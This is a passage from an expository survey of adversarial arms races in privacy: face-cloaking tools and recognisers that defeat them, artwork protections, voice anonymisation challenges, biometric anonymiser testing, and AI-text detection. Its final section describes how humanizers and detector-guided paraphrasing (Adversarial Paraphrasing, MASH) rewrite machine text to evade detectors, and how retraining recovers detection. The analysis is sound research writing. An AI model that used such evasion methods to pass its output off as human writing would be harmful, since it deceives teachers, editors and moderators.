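The owner can run the tools too, because Fawkes's code is public and LowKey has a website. The researchers ran photographs of up to 265 other celebrities through the tools, then trained WebFace to give each person's cloaked and unaltered photographs the same name. They discarded the layer that assigned names and kept the extractor. With it, users who cloaked their photographs were misidentified no more often than anyone else. Both tools also failed against the new extractor on a second collection of celebrities, which it had not been trained on.

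This is easier than ordinary adversarial training because the owner cannot change the cloak on a photograph after posting it. In ordinary adversarial training, each new version of the classifier faces new adversarial examples designed against it.

Cloaks are also easy to detect. The researchers trained a detector on altered and unaltered photographs of 25 people and tested it on photographs of 20 others. At the tools' strongest settings, it caught 99.8% of the altered photographs, and 99.8% of the photographs it flagged were altered. A detector trained only on Fawkes was 99.4% accurate on LowKey, but one trained only on LowKey was 71.9% accurate on Fawkes. Shan and colleagues had found that users could avoid detection, but they tested methods that look for unusual patterns in the extractor's features, not a detector trained on Fawkes's output.

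An owner with a detector can discard a user's cloaked photographs and keep any unaltered ones. In the toy example, a single unaltered photograph at 10 would be enough to identify the user, because it is closer to the street camera's 11 than Bob is. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that one such photograph also defeated real cloaking tools. They add that detection could itself harm users, since the police might take an interest in anyone who tries to hide.

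### Waiting for a better extractor

The owner doesn't even need to know that cloaks exist. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tried the tools against extractors whose developers had not prepared for them:

| Extractor | Fawkes 0.3 (July 2020) | Fawkes 1.0 (April 2021) | LowKey (January 2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace | Protects | Protects | Protects |
| FaceNet, VGG-Face, ArcFace | Fails | Protects | Protects |
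| Celeb1M | Fails | Protects | Protects |
| MagFace (March 2021) | Fails | Fails | Protects |
| Fine-tuned CLIP (January 2021) | Fails | Fails | Mostly fails |

"Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition" concludes that new techniques broke each tool less than a year after its release. The release dates make this weaker evidence that the owner of a recognition system can defeat a cloak by waiting for newer models. Fawkes 0.3 failed against extractors that already existed when it was released, so its problem was that its cloaks transferred poorly from WebFace, its surrogate model. Fawkes 1.0 came out a month after MagFace, the extractor that defeated it. LowKey came out in the same month as CLIP, which defeated it after fine-tuning, although the fine-tuning method was newer. The table does show that an owner can defeat a cloak by switching extractors without knowing anything about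 the tool that made it.

CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions, wasn't designed to recognise faces. Unmodified, it identified 83% of unaltered photographs and misidentified LowKey users 29% of the time. Fine-tuning it on faces raised its accuracy on unaltered photographs above 95% but removed most of its resistance to cloaks. The researchers then took a weighted average of the original and fine-tuned models' parameters, which gave 92% accuracy on unaltered photographs and a 16% error rate for LowKey users. LowKey still doubled the error rate, but it didn't hide its users, whom the recogniser identified 84% of the time.

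The owner can also resist cloaking without losing accuracy on people who don't cloak their photographs. A recogniser usually places a cloaked photograph far from every real face, so one built on cloaked photographs tends to find no close match for the user. The owner can therefore run MagFace first, which is 96.6% accurate on unaltered photographs, and use CLIP only when MagFace's confidence is low. This combination was at least as accurate as MagFace alone on unaltered photographs and kept most of CLIP's resistance to cloaks.

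A separate experiment with pictures of ordinary objects gives better evidence of how well altered pictures hold up against newer models. The researchers altered pictures to fool four image classifiers that were current in 2015, then tested them on later classifiers. A model from December 2015 got 8% of the altered pictures right. The best model from 2017 got 25%, the best from 2018 got 49%, and one from October 2020 got 57%, compared with 83% on unaltered pictures. Progress wasn't steady, and every model from 2019 did worse than the best from 2018, but the owner of a recognition system can use whichever model works best.

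Switching to a better tool doesn't protect photographs already cloaked with an older one. Against the Celeb1M extractor, Fawkes 1.0 alone produced a 100% error rate. When users had cloaked half their photographs with version 0.3 and half with version 1.0, the error rate was 6%. The old cloaks had never worked against Celeb1M, so those photographs were as useful to the face recognition system's owner as unaltered ones.

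A cloak that lasts a year might still be worthwhile for someone who needs to avoid recognition during that year. But the owner of a recognition system who keeps the camera footage can run it through next year's extractor and identify the person then. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worry that trusting a cloak leaves some people worse off, because they post photographs they would otherwise not have posted. They argue that even a perfect cloak would have come too late for most people, because an owner can build the gallery from photographs posted before the first cloaking tools appeared. They favour legislation instead.

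The Fawkes team had written in their paper that they were "under no illusion" that the system was future-proof. Ben Zhao, one of the designers, told UChicago CS, his department's news service, that he expected countermeasures in the short term but thought such tools would remain significant in the long run. Wenger was less hopeful. In Capetowner's *This tool could protect your photos from facial recognition* (2020), she called the contest a cat-and-mouse game and said that "no matter which approach you use, you lose", though she wanted people to have both technical and legal protection.

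The closest thing to a reply from the team is the survey by Wenger and colleagues, who concede most of the argument. They write that no existing tool gives strong protection against recognisers that keep improving, and that a recogniser's owner wins by breaking a cloak once, whether after a month or a year. They recommend looking for cloaks with provable guarantees or ways to keep photographs out of galleries.

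Fawkes was still available in early 2026, but its last update was in May 2022, by which time people had downloaded it more than 840,000 times. BGR suggests checking a cloak by asking a chatbot whether the original and cloaked photographs show the same person. The result applies only to the model tested, so a cloak that passes may still fail against later models.

### Secret settings for each user

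Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest that a tool might withstand an owner who trains on the tools' output if it gave each user secret random settings, much as some traffic defences use secret keys. Learning to ignore one user's cloaks then wouldn't help with another's, but they call designing such a tool an open problem. Choosing targets at random doesn't seem to be enough. Fawkes, as Shan and colleagues describe it, already draws its candidate targets at random, and the retrained extractor still recognised users who weren't in its training data.

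Even a well-designed secret wouldn't stop an owner who waits, because it is meant to keep the owner from producing useful training examples, which this owner doesn't need. MagFace, for example, withstood Fawkes 1.0 without training on its cloaks. Changing the secret regularly wouldn't help much either, because photographs already posted keep their old cloaks.

### Newer tools for faces

Papers on newer cloaks report good results against existing recognisers. *Protego* (2025) tests its cloak on photographs of 20 celebrities, using publicly available recognisers, including some not used to design the cloak. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) introduces FaceCloak, which uses one photograph to compute a mask that the user can apply to all their others. The paper compares FaceCloak with 29 other methods on ten recognition models. Better transfer between recognisers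 would fix what went wrong with Fawkes 0.3, but success against existing recognisers doesn't show that a cloak will work against future ones.

Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DivTrackee versus DynTracker*, found that the owner of a face recognition system may not have to wait or retrain. Their method, DynTracker, searches a collection of photographs for one person, adds every match to the gallery and searches again until it finds no more. In a test on one celebrity that started from a single cloaked photograph, the first search found about 39% of the person's unaltered photographs when Fawkes made the cloak and 9% when LowKey did. Repeated searches found about 99% with either cloak. Each match is unaltered, so it is a much better reference than the cloaked photograph.

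DynTracker also affects tools that alter the picture to be recognised. When people post altered photographs online, the recogniser's owner can save them and try again. When Clip2Protect added artificial make-up to one person's photographs, the first search found 34% of them, but repeated searches found 98%. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues think such tools favour the user, because the owner has to commit to a recogniser first and the user can adapt to it. That is true where the owner can't try again, such as at a checkpoint that examines a face once and keeps no images.

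Fan and colleagues blame the altered photographs' similarity to one another, since each one that DynTracker finds helps it find others. Their tool, DivTrackee, steers each photograph towards a different, randomly chosen face and penalises resemblance to photographs it has already altered. They report that it consistently improved protection by more than 40%. This is a real improvement, but DynTracker never retrains its extractor, so DivTrackee faced an easier test than Fawkes and LowKey did in Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' experiments.

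*Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) describes face-paint disguises that were highly effective against convolutional networks, the older standard design for image recognition, but had mixed results against vision transformers, a newer design. The simulations also overestimated how well the disguises worked on real faces.

### Protecting artists' images

Artists who post their work have a similar problem, because they want people to see it but don't want developers to train image generators on it. Here the artist is the defender and does the concealing, and the developer takes the place of the recogniser's owner. Glaze makes small changes to an image so that a generator learns the wrong style from it. Nightshade's changes are meant to damage the generator itself by teaching it to associate a word with the wrong kind of picture. *Glaze* (2023) acknowledges that developers can use older, unprotected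 works and that the tool may not be future-proof, two limits it shares with Fawkes.

In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) ran these public tools to produce altered images and trained a network to recognise the alterations, roughly as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had done with Fawkes and LowKey. LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade images with no false alarms, and one network could recognise the output of several tools. LightShed also removes the alteration by estimating what the tool added to the image and subtracting it (*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, 2025).

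Glaze's history looks more like an arms race. According to *GLEAN* (2024), the Glaze team responded to earlier removal methods with version 2.1, which they said was more resistant. GLEAN's developers then trained a new removal program on the output of version 2.1, with promising results. Each update can help protect new work, but images already online keep the old protection, and a developer can still use them to copy the artist's style.

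Nightshade may still be useful when developers can detect it. *Nightshade* (2023) argues that if developers leave out altered images, the artist has got what they wanted, and that any filter would have to process millions or billions of images. LightShed weakens the first argument, because a developer who can repair an image has no need to leave it out. The second may hold up better, because Nightshade can succeed by making unauthorised training more expensive than a licence, even if a determined developer could undo the changes. Someone looking for one person's face has far fewer photographs to process, so cost is less of an obstacle.

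## Anonymising recorded speech

A speech recording can identify the speaker by their words, as a written text can, and by their voice, which is a physical trait that is hard to change, like a face in a photograph. Voice anonymisation alters the voice and keeps the words. A call centre might use it before sending recordings to an outside company that transcribes them and assesses the callers' emotions. The defender is the speaker, who conceals their identity, and the attacker tries to uncover it. Since 2022, the field's main competition has judged every anonymiser by how well it withstands a retrained attacker, so its results show how much passing that test proves.

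### Speaker verification and the equal error rate

The attacker uses speaker verification to decide whether two recordings have the same speaker. A neural network turns each recording into a list of numbers, and a program measures how similar the two lists are. If the similarity exceeds a threshold θ, the program classifies the recordings as having the same speaker. In tests of anonymisers, the attacker compares enrolment recordings, whose speaker the attacker knows, with a trial recording, which its speaker anonymised before sharing.

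The program can miss a same-speaker pair or raise a false alarm on a different-speaker pair. A higher threshold causes more misses and fewer false alarms. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two match:

EER = P_miss(θ) = P_fa(θ)

A lower EER means a stronger attacker. The speaker is best protected at 50%, the error rate of random guessing. If same-speaker and different-speaker pairs are equally common, the program is right 1 − EER of the time at that threshold, so the total variation distance between the two kinds of pair is at least 1 − 2 × EER. An EER of 41% implies a distance of at least 0.18.

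*Benchmarking and challenges in security and privacy for voice biometrics* (2021) explains that a perfect anonymiser would make the scores of same-speaker and different-speaker pairs overlap completely. An EER of 50% doesn't prove that they overlap completely. Suppose half of the same-speaker pairs scored very high, the other half scored very low, and all different-speaker pairs scored in between. The EER would be 50%, but a rule with two thresholds would classify every pair correctly.

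### Replacing the voice

The main competition is the VoicePrivacy Challenge, which began in 2020. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026), reporting on the 2024 edition, describe a basic anonymiser called B1:

1. It extracts a sequence of features for the speech sounds, the pitch at each moment, and an x-vector, a list of 512 numbers that summarises the voice.
2. It compares the x-vector with those of a pool of other speakers, takes the 200 most different, and averages a random 100 of them.
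3. A neural network synthesises new speech from the original sounds, the original pitch and the averaged x-vector.

The anonymised speech sounds like someone else, whom researchers call a pseudo-speaker, but its sound features and pitch can still carry traces of the original voice. A later system, B5, replaces each feature with the nearest entry in a fixed list, which discards some of the detail that differs between speakers. Another, B3, converts the speech to phonetic symbols and multiplies the pitch and energy of each sound by random factors between 0.6 and 1.4.

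The most thorough entry in 2024, T8-1, transcribed each recording and synthesised new speech from the text. Its EER was 49.5%, the highest of the 36 systems submitted. The new audio depends on the old only through the transcript, so no recogniser can extract more from it about the original speaker than the transcript contains.

But the transcript also discards how the person was speaking. The average recall of a program that recognises four emotions fell from 71% on the original speech to 30.6% on the anonymised speech, where chance is 25%. Because entrants to the challenge are asked to preserve emotion, most pass some of the speaker's manner into the output, where an attacker may be able to find traces of the speaker's identity.

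### What the attacker trains on

The first challenge tested anonymisers against three attackers. The lazy-informed one lies between the Ignorant and Semi-Informed attackers that Srivastava and colleagues had defined. The last column gives EERs from *The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge* (2021):

| Attacker | Recogniser's training speech | Enrolment speech | EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Original | Original | Many systems above 50% |
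| Lazy-informed | Original | Anonymised | 33–43% for the best systems |
| Semi-informed | Anonymised | Anonymised | 16–26% for the best systems |

The semi-informed attacker doesn't know which pseudo-speaker was chosen for each recording. *Anonymizing Speech* (2023) calls this attacker the most realistic, since a fully informed one would need to know the target voice for every recording. The later challenges dropped the two weaker attackers.

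How the attacker retrains also matters. In 2020, the semi-informed attacker's training data gave each speaker a single pseudo-voice. A recogniser can do well on such data by learning the pseudo-voices, which won't help it identify speakers in new recordings. According to *The VoicePrivacy 2022 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2022), the organisers changed the method so that the anonymiser picks a new pseudo-voice for every training recording. A speaker's recordings then share only what the anonymiser failed to change, so the recogniser has to learn to identify speakers from that.

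The 2024 attacker trained its recogniser from scratch on 104,014 anonymised recordings of 921 audiobook readers. *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure* (Chandra, Pettenò and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of retrained recogniser with one trained on original speech. Each recogniser ranked 40 speakers by their similarity to each anonymised recording, and the researchers counted how often the right speaker came first, which would happen 2.5% of the time by chance. The EERs are for the retrained attacker and come from *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2024).

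| Anonymiser | Identified, recogniser trained on original speech | Identified, recogniser trained on anonymised speech | EER, retrained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | – | 4.6% |
| B3 | 3.6% | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| B4 | 3.1% | 12.4% | 30.3% |
| B5 | 2.5% | 7.6% | 34.3% |
| T8-5 | 6.3% | 4.6% | 41.3% |
| T10-2 | 20.8% | 69.4% | 40.4% |
| T12-5 | 3.0% | 5.4% | 42.8% |
| T25-1 | 4.0% | 4.9% | 42.1% |

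B5 reduced the frozen recogniser's accuracy to exactly chance, and retraining tripled it. The test in the first column is closer to a lazy-informed attack than to an ignorant one, because it compared anonymised recordings with each other. An ignorant attacker would probably have done worse.

T10-2 has almost the same EER as T8-5, but the retrained recogniser identified its speakers 69.4% of the time, more often than a recogniser identified speakers from unaltered speech. Chandra and colleagues suspect that the enrolment recordings for T10-2 kept their original voices. The standard test would then have compared real voices with pseudo-voices, and that mismatch alone could produce a high EER. If they are right, Chandra and colleagues' own test also included some unprotected recordings, because it pooled enrolment and trial speech, so the 69.4% may overstate how easily an attacker could identify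 speakers from protected recordings. T10-2's designers also broke a challenge rule by not anonymising their training data recording by recording, which weakens the attacker.

The EER of T12-5 is uncertain too. Chandra and colleagues list it as 33.2%, nearly ten points below the figure in the table, and don't explain the difference. The lower figure is more plausible, since T12-5 is B5 with smoother pitch and B5's EER is 34.3%.

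### A competition for attackers

The organisers define an anonymiser's level of privacy as the lowest error rate any attacker can achieve. A single attacker's EER is therefore only an upper limit on privacy. To find a tighter limit, they held a second competition, this time for attackers. In *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge*, Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2025) report 55 entries from 11 teams against the seven anonymisers in the table. The baseline was the retrained attacker from 2024. The best entries' EERs were 7 to 18 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of 25–44%, depending on the anonymiser.

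The baseline attacker had already trained on speech from the anonymiser it was attacking, so the gains came from better use of that speech. The team with the best attacker on six of the seven systems started with a recogniser trained on a large collection of ordinary speech. The team then adapted it to anonymised speech with LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights. The baseline had to use the same 921 altered voices to learn both what distinguishes speakers in general and what the anonymiser leaves behind.

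Another team did best against T8-5. It trained its feature extractor on a mixture of datasets, hid random parts of the audio during training so that the network couldn't rely on any one cue, and trained a separate scoring module on anonymised speech. Other successful teams used features from wav2vec 2.0, a network trained on large amounts of unlabelled speech, or used voice conversion to make recordings more uniform before comparing them. Most teams changed several things at once, so the results don't show how much each change contributed.

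The organisers concluded that earlier tests had overestimated privacy but that the best anonymisers still gave moderate protection, with EERs above 25%. Their 2026 report on the 2024 challenge is inconsistent about how far the attacks lowered EERs. In one place it puts all seven systems at 20% or more, but its conclusion states that the attacks brought the four strongest below 20%. Those four started between 40.4% and 42.8%, and the attacks lowered EERs by at most 18 points, so none of the four can have fallen below about 22%.

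The 2026 report also warns that a high EER can mean that the attacker generalises poorly, not that the anonymiser is strong. T8-5 appears to be an example. It chooses at random, in proportions of 40 to 60, between transcribing a recording as T8-1 does and replacing each short slice of speech with similar slices from another speaker. Against the standard attacker, systems that only replaced slices typically had EERs of 10% or less. Suppose an attacker could tell which method had produced a recording and did as well on each as the standard attacker did on that method alone. Even if transcription had the larger share, the attacker's EER would be about

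0.6 × 49.5% + 0.4 × 10% ≈ 34%

The standard attacker's equal error rate on the mixture was 41%, so it probably failed to learn something it could learn when trained on one method at a time. The recogniser trained on original speech identified slightly more T8-5 speakers than the retrained one did, which is consistent with this explanation.

For the next round, the organisers strengthened the standard attacker. In *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues describe a recogniser trained on about 9,000 hours of speech from seven voice-conversion programs and then fine-tuned on each anonymiser's output. The initial training therefore covers many ways of replacing a voice. The new test also includes pairs of speakers of different genders, so its EERs won't be directly comparable with those from 2024.

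### Cues that anonymisers leave alone

A stronger recogniser still can't use information it doesn't measure. Most anonymisers concentrate on timbre, the quality that makes two voices sound different when they say the same thing at the same pitch, but people also differ in how long they hold particular sounds, where they pause and how their pitch moves. B3, for example, replaces the voice and randomises the pitch but copies the original length of every sound.

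Tomashenko, Vincent and Tommasi (2024), in *Analysis of Speech Temporal Dynamics in the Context of Speaker Verification*, found that the lengths of speech sounds alone could help identify speakers, even after anonymisation. In *Exploiting Context-dependent Duration Features for Voice Anonymization Attack Systems* (2025), they improved the attack by accounting for the context in which each sound occurs. Choosing pseudo-voices at random gives no protection against this attack, because the timing is the same whichever voice the anonymiser picks. Website defences that use secret padding but leave some features of the traffic unchanged have the same weakness.

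An attacker can also train a recogniser to ignore timbre. Chandra and colleagues tested one trained on voice-converted speech, in which the timbre had changed but rhythm and speaking style had largely survived. After retraining on anonymised speech, it ranked the correct speaker first more often than a standard recogniser did for every anonymisation system except T10-2. *Identity leakage through accent cues in voice anonymisation* (2026) reports that accents also survive anonymisation and help identify speakers, and that speakers with some accents get less protection than others.

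Designers can alter these cues too, and some have begun to change the lengths of sounds. But the speaker may want to keep some of them. Emotion affects pitch and rhythm, for instance, so an anonymiser that flattens both would fail the challenge's test of whether emotion survives.

*Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation* (2026) describes a newer defence that interferes with retraining. It adds noise to recordings so that the anonymiser works badly when an attacker runs it on them to produce enrolment examples. Those examples then no longer match the speaker's anonymised speech, which makes the attack less effective whichever recogniser the attacker uses. Recordings that the attacker already has without the noise would presumably still work, as old photographs do against face cloaks. The suspected fault in T10-2 is a reason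 to test this defence in another way too, because a mismatch between enrolment and trial speech can raise the EER even if the anonymised recordings remain easy to link to each other.

### What an average leaves out

An EER averages over speakers, but protection can differ a good deal between them. One system in the 2024 challenge had an EER of 34% for women and 20% for men. *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization* (2026), which covers nearly 5,000 speakers, finds that a person's risk depends jointly on the anonymiser, the attacker and the amount of speech. *VoxAnon* (2026) therefore tests each anonymiser against four different attackers.

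The amount of speech matters because a real attacker may be able to combine several recordings of the same person, such as parts of one phone call, while the standard test uses one trial recording at a time. Errors on the same voice probably aren't independent, though, so extra recordings would help the attacker less than a simple majority-vote calculation suggests.

Attackers may also know something besides the audio. Thiombiano, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Side Information on Voice Privacy*, gave 22,024 real speakers invented home locations that matched census statistics, and anonymised their speech with B1. The attacker had to find a rule that picked out exactly one person. If a rule matches each of n people independently with probability 1/n, it picks out exactly one with probability

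(1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹

which is about 37% for large n. With a single recording and no location, the semi-informed attacker succeeded 38.0% of the time, barely better than chance. When the attacker also knew each speaker's household size and small census area, the success rate rose to 71.8%.

Knowing the location reduces the number of candidates, which could alone make someone easier to identify. Thiombiano and colleagues therefore recalculated the success rate expected by chance for each smaller group, and the attacker still beat it by 34 percentage points. The voice evidence was too weak to pick one person out of thousands, but often strong enough to pick one out of a few neighbours. Because the locations were invented, these figures show how such an attack could work, but not how often it would succeed against real people.

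### Testing other biometric data

Biometric data are measurements of a person's body or behaviour, such as their face, voice or way of walking (gait). In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Hanisch, Todt and colleagues (2023) found that tests of face and gait anonymisers often used a recogniser trained only on unaltered data, though researchers had tried retraining on altered faces as early as 2005. They make three recommendations that apply to all biometric data.

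First, the tester should train the recogniser on anonymised data, including any data from other people used in pretraining. In the researchers' tests on photographs of 1,000 celebrities, recognisers with ordinary pretraining were less than 30% accurate on every face anonymiser except Fawkes. Pretraining one of them, ArcFace, on anonymised photographs of other people raised its accuracy above 60% for blurring, randomly removed pixels and Fawkes. On recordings of 57 people walking, a recogniser trained on unaltered data scored at chance against every anonymiser, and retraining raised its accuracy against most of them.

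Training a recogniser only on anonymised data doesn't always work best. With two of the noise-based gait anonymisers, the recogniser did best when only a quarter of its training examples were anonymised and worst when all of them were. Hanisch and colleagues think it needs some examples that haven't been anonymised to learn what distinguishes people, which would also explain why starting from ordinary speech helped the winning voice attackers. A tester who trains only on anonymised data could therefore overestimate the protection because the recogniser was poorly trained.

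They also recommend trying several recognisers, because the most accurate one on clear data may not be the most accurate on altered data. Eigenfaces, an older method, was the least accurate on clear photographs but beat most of the others on blurred ones.

Their last recommendation is to test on fewer people, chosen because they are easy to tell apart. Recognition researchers prefer large groups because these make identification harder, but that difficulty also makes an anonymiser look better. Picking the people whom a recogniser identified most accurately after anonymisation worked best overall. For groups of 15 to 500 faces, this raised accuracy by more than ten points over the best of ten random groups. On the gait data, it did no better than the best random group. This method may also select some people who were identifiable only by luck, so testing on a separate set of recordings would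 give a fairer estimate of their risk.

Todt, Hanisch and Strufe (2024) built these recommendations into free software, *SEBA*, and added an attacker who first tries to undo the anonymisation. A network learns to reconstruct clear images from anonymised ones, and an ordinary recogniser then identifies the people in the reconstructions. In a trial with 100 celebrities, recognising the anonymised faces directly worked better than reconstructing them first. But blurring protected people better than masking their eyes when faces were recognised directly, and worse when they were reconstructed first. Todt and colleagues recommend running both tests and judging an anonymiser by its worse result.

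## Detecting AI-generated text after rewriting

Here, unlike in voice anonymisation, the defender does the classifying. The defender may be a teacher, editor or website moderator who wants to know whether a language model wrote a text. The concealing is done by whoever passes the text off as human writing, often after running it through a humanizer, a program that rewrites machine text to get it past detectors. Detectors also affect people who conceal nothing, because they can flag text those people wrote unaided.

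### How detectors score a text

A trained detector is a neural network that has learned from texts labelled as human or machine. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) found that these detectors were nearly perfect on texts from the collection they had trained on, but did worse on texts from another collection, written by a different language model.

A statistical detector runs text through a language model and measures how predictable the words are, since machine text tends to use more predictable words than human text. This method doesn't require labelled examples. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars are two common statistical detectors.

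Both kinds of detector give each text a score. The usual summary of their performance is AUROC, the probability that a random machine text scores higher than a random human one, where 0.5 is chance. To flag a text as machine-written, the detector's owner also has to choose a threshold, as in speaker verification. The detection rate is the share of machine texts above the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of human texts above it.

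### A limit on judging one text

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a limit that applies to every detector. At any threshold, the detection rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text:

detection rate ≤ false-positive rate + TV

AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate. The highest curve this inequality allows starts at TV, rises in a straight line and levels off at 1. The area under it gives

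AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

For TV = 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. The first inequality is more useful to someone deciding whether to accuse a student. If TV is 0.2 and the detector's owner accepts a 1% false-positive rate, even the best detector catches at most 21% of machine-generated texts. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that catching 90% at that rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

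The best detector doesn't always reach the AUROC limit. It is certain to reach the bound in the first inequality at only one threshold, which guarantees an AUROC of at least (1 + TV)/2. For TV = 0.2, the best AUROC is therefore between 0.60 and 0.68, depending on the distributions.

The limit holds for any two distributions, but it applies only to decisions about one text at a time and doesn't determine how large TV is. Sadasivan and colleagues expect detection to get harder because they assume that better language models produce text closer to human text. They tested this assumption on four sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Estimating TV over whole texts is infeasible, so they sorted the model's vocabulary into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups. The estimated distance from human web text was smaller for larger models.

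The GPT-2 estimates of total variation distance are fairly weak evidence about current chatbots. Sorting words into groups can reduce the distance but not increase it, so the true distance may be much larger than the estimates. GPT-2 was also trained only to continue text, whereas chatbots get further training that can make their writing more distinctive.

### Many texts from one source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector can often examine more than one text. For example, a moderator who suspects that an account is a bot can read all its posts.

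Suppose a phrase appears in 60% of machine texts and 40% of human texts, and nothing else differs, so the total variation distance (TV) is 0.2. A detector that checks for the phrase classifies about 60% of single texts correctly. If it takes a majority vote over 25 independent texts from the same source, it is right about 85% of the time, and with 101 texts, about 98%.

In general, the TV between collections of n texts approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows, provided the two distributions differ at all. Chakraborty and colleagues show that the number of texts needed for a given AUROC, A, grows as

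(1/TV²) · log(1/(1 − A))

Halving TV roughly quadruples the number of texts needed. The two results are consistent because the AUROC limit still applies to the collection as a whole, but it depends on the collection's TV, which is larger than the TV for one text.

The reply assumes that every text in the collection comes from the same kind of source, so it doesn't cover a student who uses a chatbot for one essay in five. It also assumes that the texts are independent, though Chakraborty and colleagues extend the result to dependent texts, which raises the number needed. Their best detector requires the exact distributions of human and AI text, while a real one has to estimate them from examples that a new rewriter can make obsolete. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey that covers both results, calls the single-text limit pessimistic because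 it ignores the number and length of texts.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs, using a simple classifier that counts words. Its AUROC rose from 0.73 with one passage to 0.97 with two. That improvement is suspiciously large, because combining two independent scores that each have an AUROC of 0.73 gives only about 0.81 if the scores follow bell curves of equal width. Something else in the paired experiment, such as how they built the training pairs, probably accounts for part of the gain.

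### Rewriting with a detector's help

The simplest way to disguise machine text is to have another model paraphrase it. In 2023, Sadasivan and colleagues found that paraphrasing reduced the detection rate of a trained OpenAI detector from 100% to 60%, at a 1% false-positive rate.

Plain paraphrasing has since become less effective. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) ran the 2023 paraphraser DIPPER once over machine texts and tested nine detectors. AUROC rose for five, but all nine caught fewer texts at a 1% false-positive rate. For Binoculars, AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.935 while the detection rate fell from 74% to 68%. A higher AUROC therefore doesn't guarantee better detection at the threshold used in practice.

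In *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025) use a detector to guide the paraphrasing. At each step, a language model proposes several likely next words, the detector scores the text with each one added, and the program keeps the word that makes the text look most human. With OpenAI's detector as the guide, this reduced Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate by 99%, whereas plain paraphrasing increased it by 15%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the method works on detectors other than the one guiding it because good detectors all learn roughly the same picture of human writing. They didn't retrain any detector on the paraphrases.

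Gu, Li and Hu (2026), in *MASH*, built a rewriter that imitates human style more directly:

1. A language model paraphrases human texts, which gives pairs of a machine version and a human original.
2. A small model learns from these pairs to turn the machine version back into the human original.
3. The small model trains further to prefer the human original to those of its own attempts that the detector catches.
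4. GPT-5 corrects the rewritten sentences, and the program keeps a correction only if the detector still labels the text human.

The rewriter needs only the detector's scores or labels. On average, 92% of its rewrites passed as human-written across six kinds of text and five detectors, including two commercial ones.

### What retraining recovers

Gu and colleagues then retrained one of the detectors, a neural network called RoBERTa, on 1,000 human texts and 1,000 machine texts that MASH had rewritten. Evasion is the share of rewritten texts that the detector labelled human, out of 100 in each row:

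| Kind of text | Evasion, frozen | Evasion, retrained | Accuracy on unaltered text, frozen | Accuracy on unaltered text, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 95% | 1% | 99.7% | 30.6% |
| Reuters news | 73% | 0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Short stories | 90% | 1% | 99.1% | 87.3% |
| Books | 87% | 12% | 99.4% | 95.4% |
| Wikipedia articles | 98% | 0% | 99.0% | 83.8% |
| Scientific papers | 100% | 0% | 99.6% | 87.8% |

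Retraining removed nearly all of MASH's advantage, much as it had for Carlini–Wagner padding in website fingerprinting. On news, the retrained detector caught all the rewrites and made almost no mistakes on unaltered text, so the distributions of human and rewritten news must still be far apart. In a plot by Gu and colleagues, rewritten texts appear among human ones, but the plot uses features from a detector that had not been trained on rewritten text. It shows that MASH moved the text into the region where that detector placed human writing, but not that the text is hard to tell from human writing.

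Retraining lowered accuracy on unaltered text by an average of 18.7 points, or 8.6 points when student essays are excluded. The training set contained no unaltered machine text, so the detector may have become worse at recognizing it. If so, the owner could avoid much of the loss by adding such text to the training set or by running the old detector alongside the new one.

Gu and colleagues don't report how many of the new errors were missed machine texts and how many were human texts flagged as machine-written. The detector's accuracy on unaltered essays was 30.6%. If half of those essays were human, it flagged at least 38.8% of the human ones, because missing every machine essay would account for only 50 percentage points of the 69.4% error rate. A teacher could not use such a detector, even though it catches 99% of rewritten essays.

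The experiment also covers only one round of detector retraining. Gu and colleagues didn't train MASH again against the retrained detector, although MASH's third step would allow it.

### Rewriters the detector has never seen

An owner who retrains a detector on MASH's output knows which rewriter to expect. In practice, people can choose from many rewriters, so the owner wants training against one to help against others.

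*RADAR* (2023) was an early attempt to train a detector that can recognize AI-generated text after paraphrasing. A language model first produces machine texts by completing the openings of human texts. A second model then paraphrases them to evade the detector. The detector trains on the human texts, the original machine texts and the paraphrases. The detector and paraphraser continue to train against each other, which is meant to help the detector learn general features of machine writing.

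RADAR resisted paraphrasing to some extent. When Cheng and colleagues tested it, plain paraphrasing increased its detection rate by almost 9%. But paraphrasing guided by OpenAI's detector reduced the rate by 64%, without using RADAR's scores.

Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, tested RADAR on a more recent humanizer. They took 92 passages by US federal agencies and had language models rewrite them in a stereotypical machine style. A humanizer that anyone can download then rewrote these drafts. The table shows how well five detectors distinguished the human originals from each version:

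| Detector | AUROC, drafts | AUROC, humanized | Humanized texts caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.943 | 0.864 | 57% |
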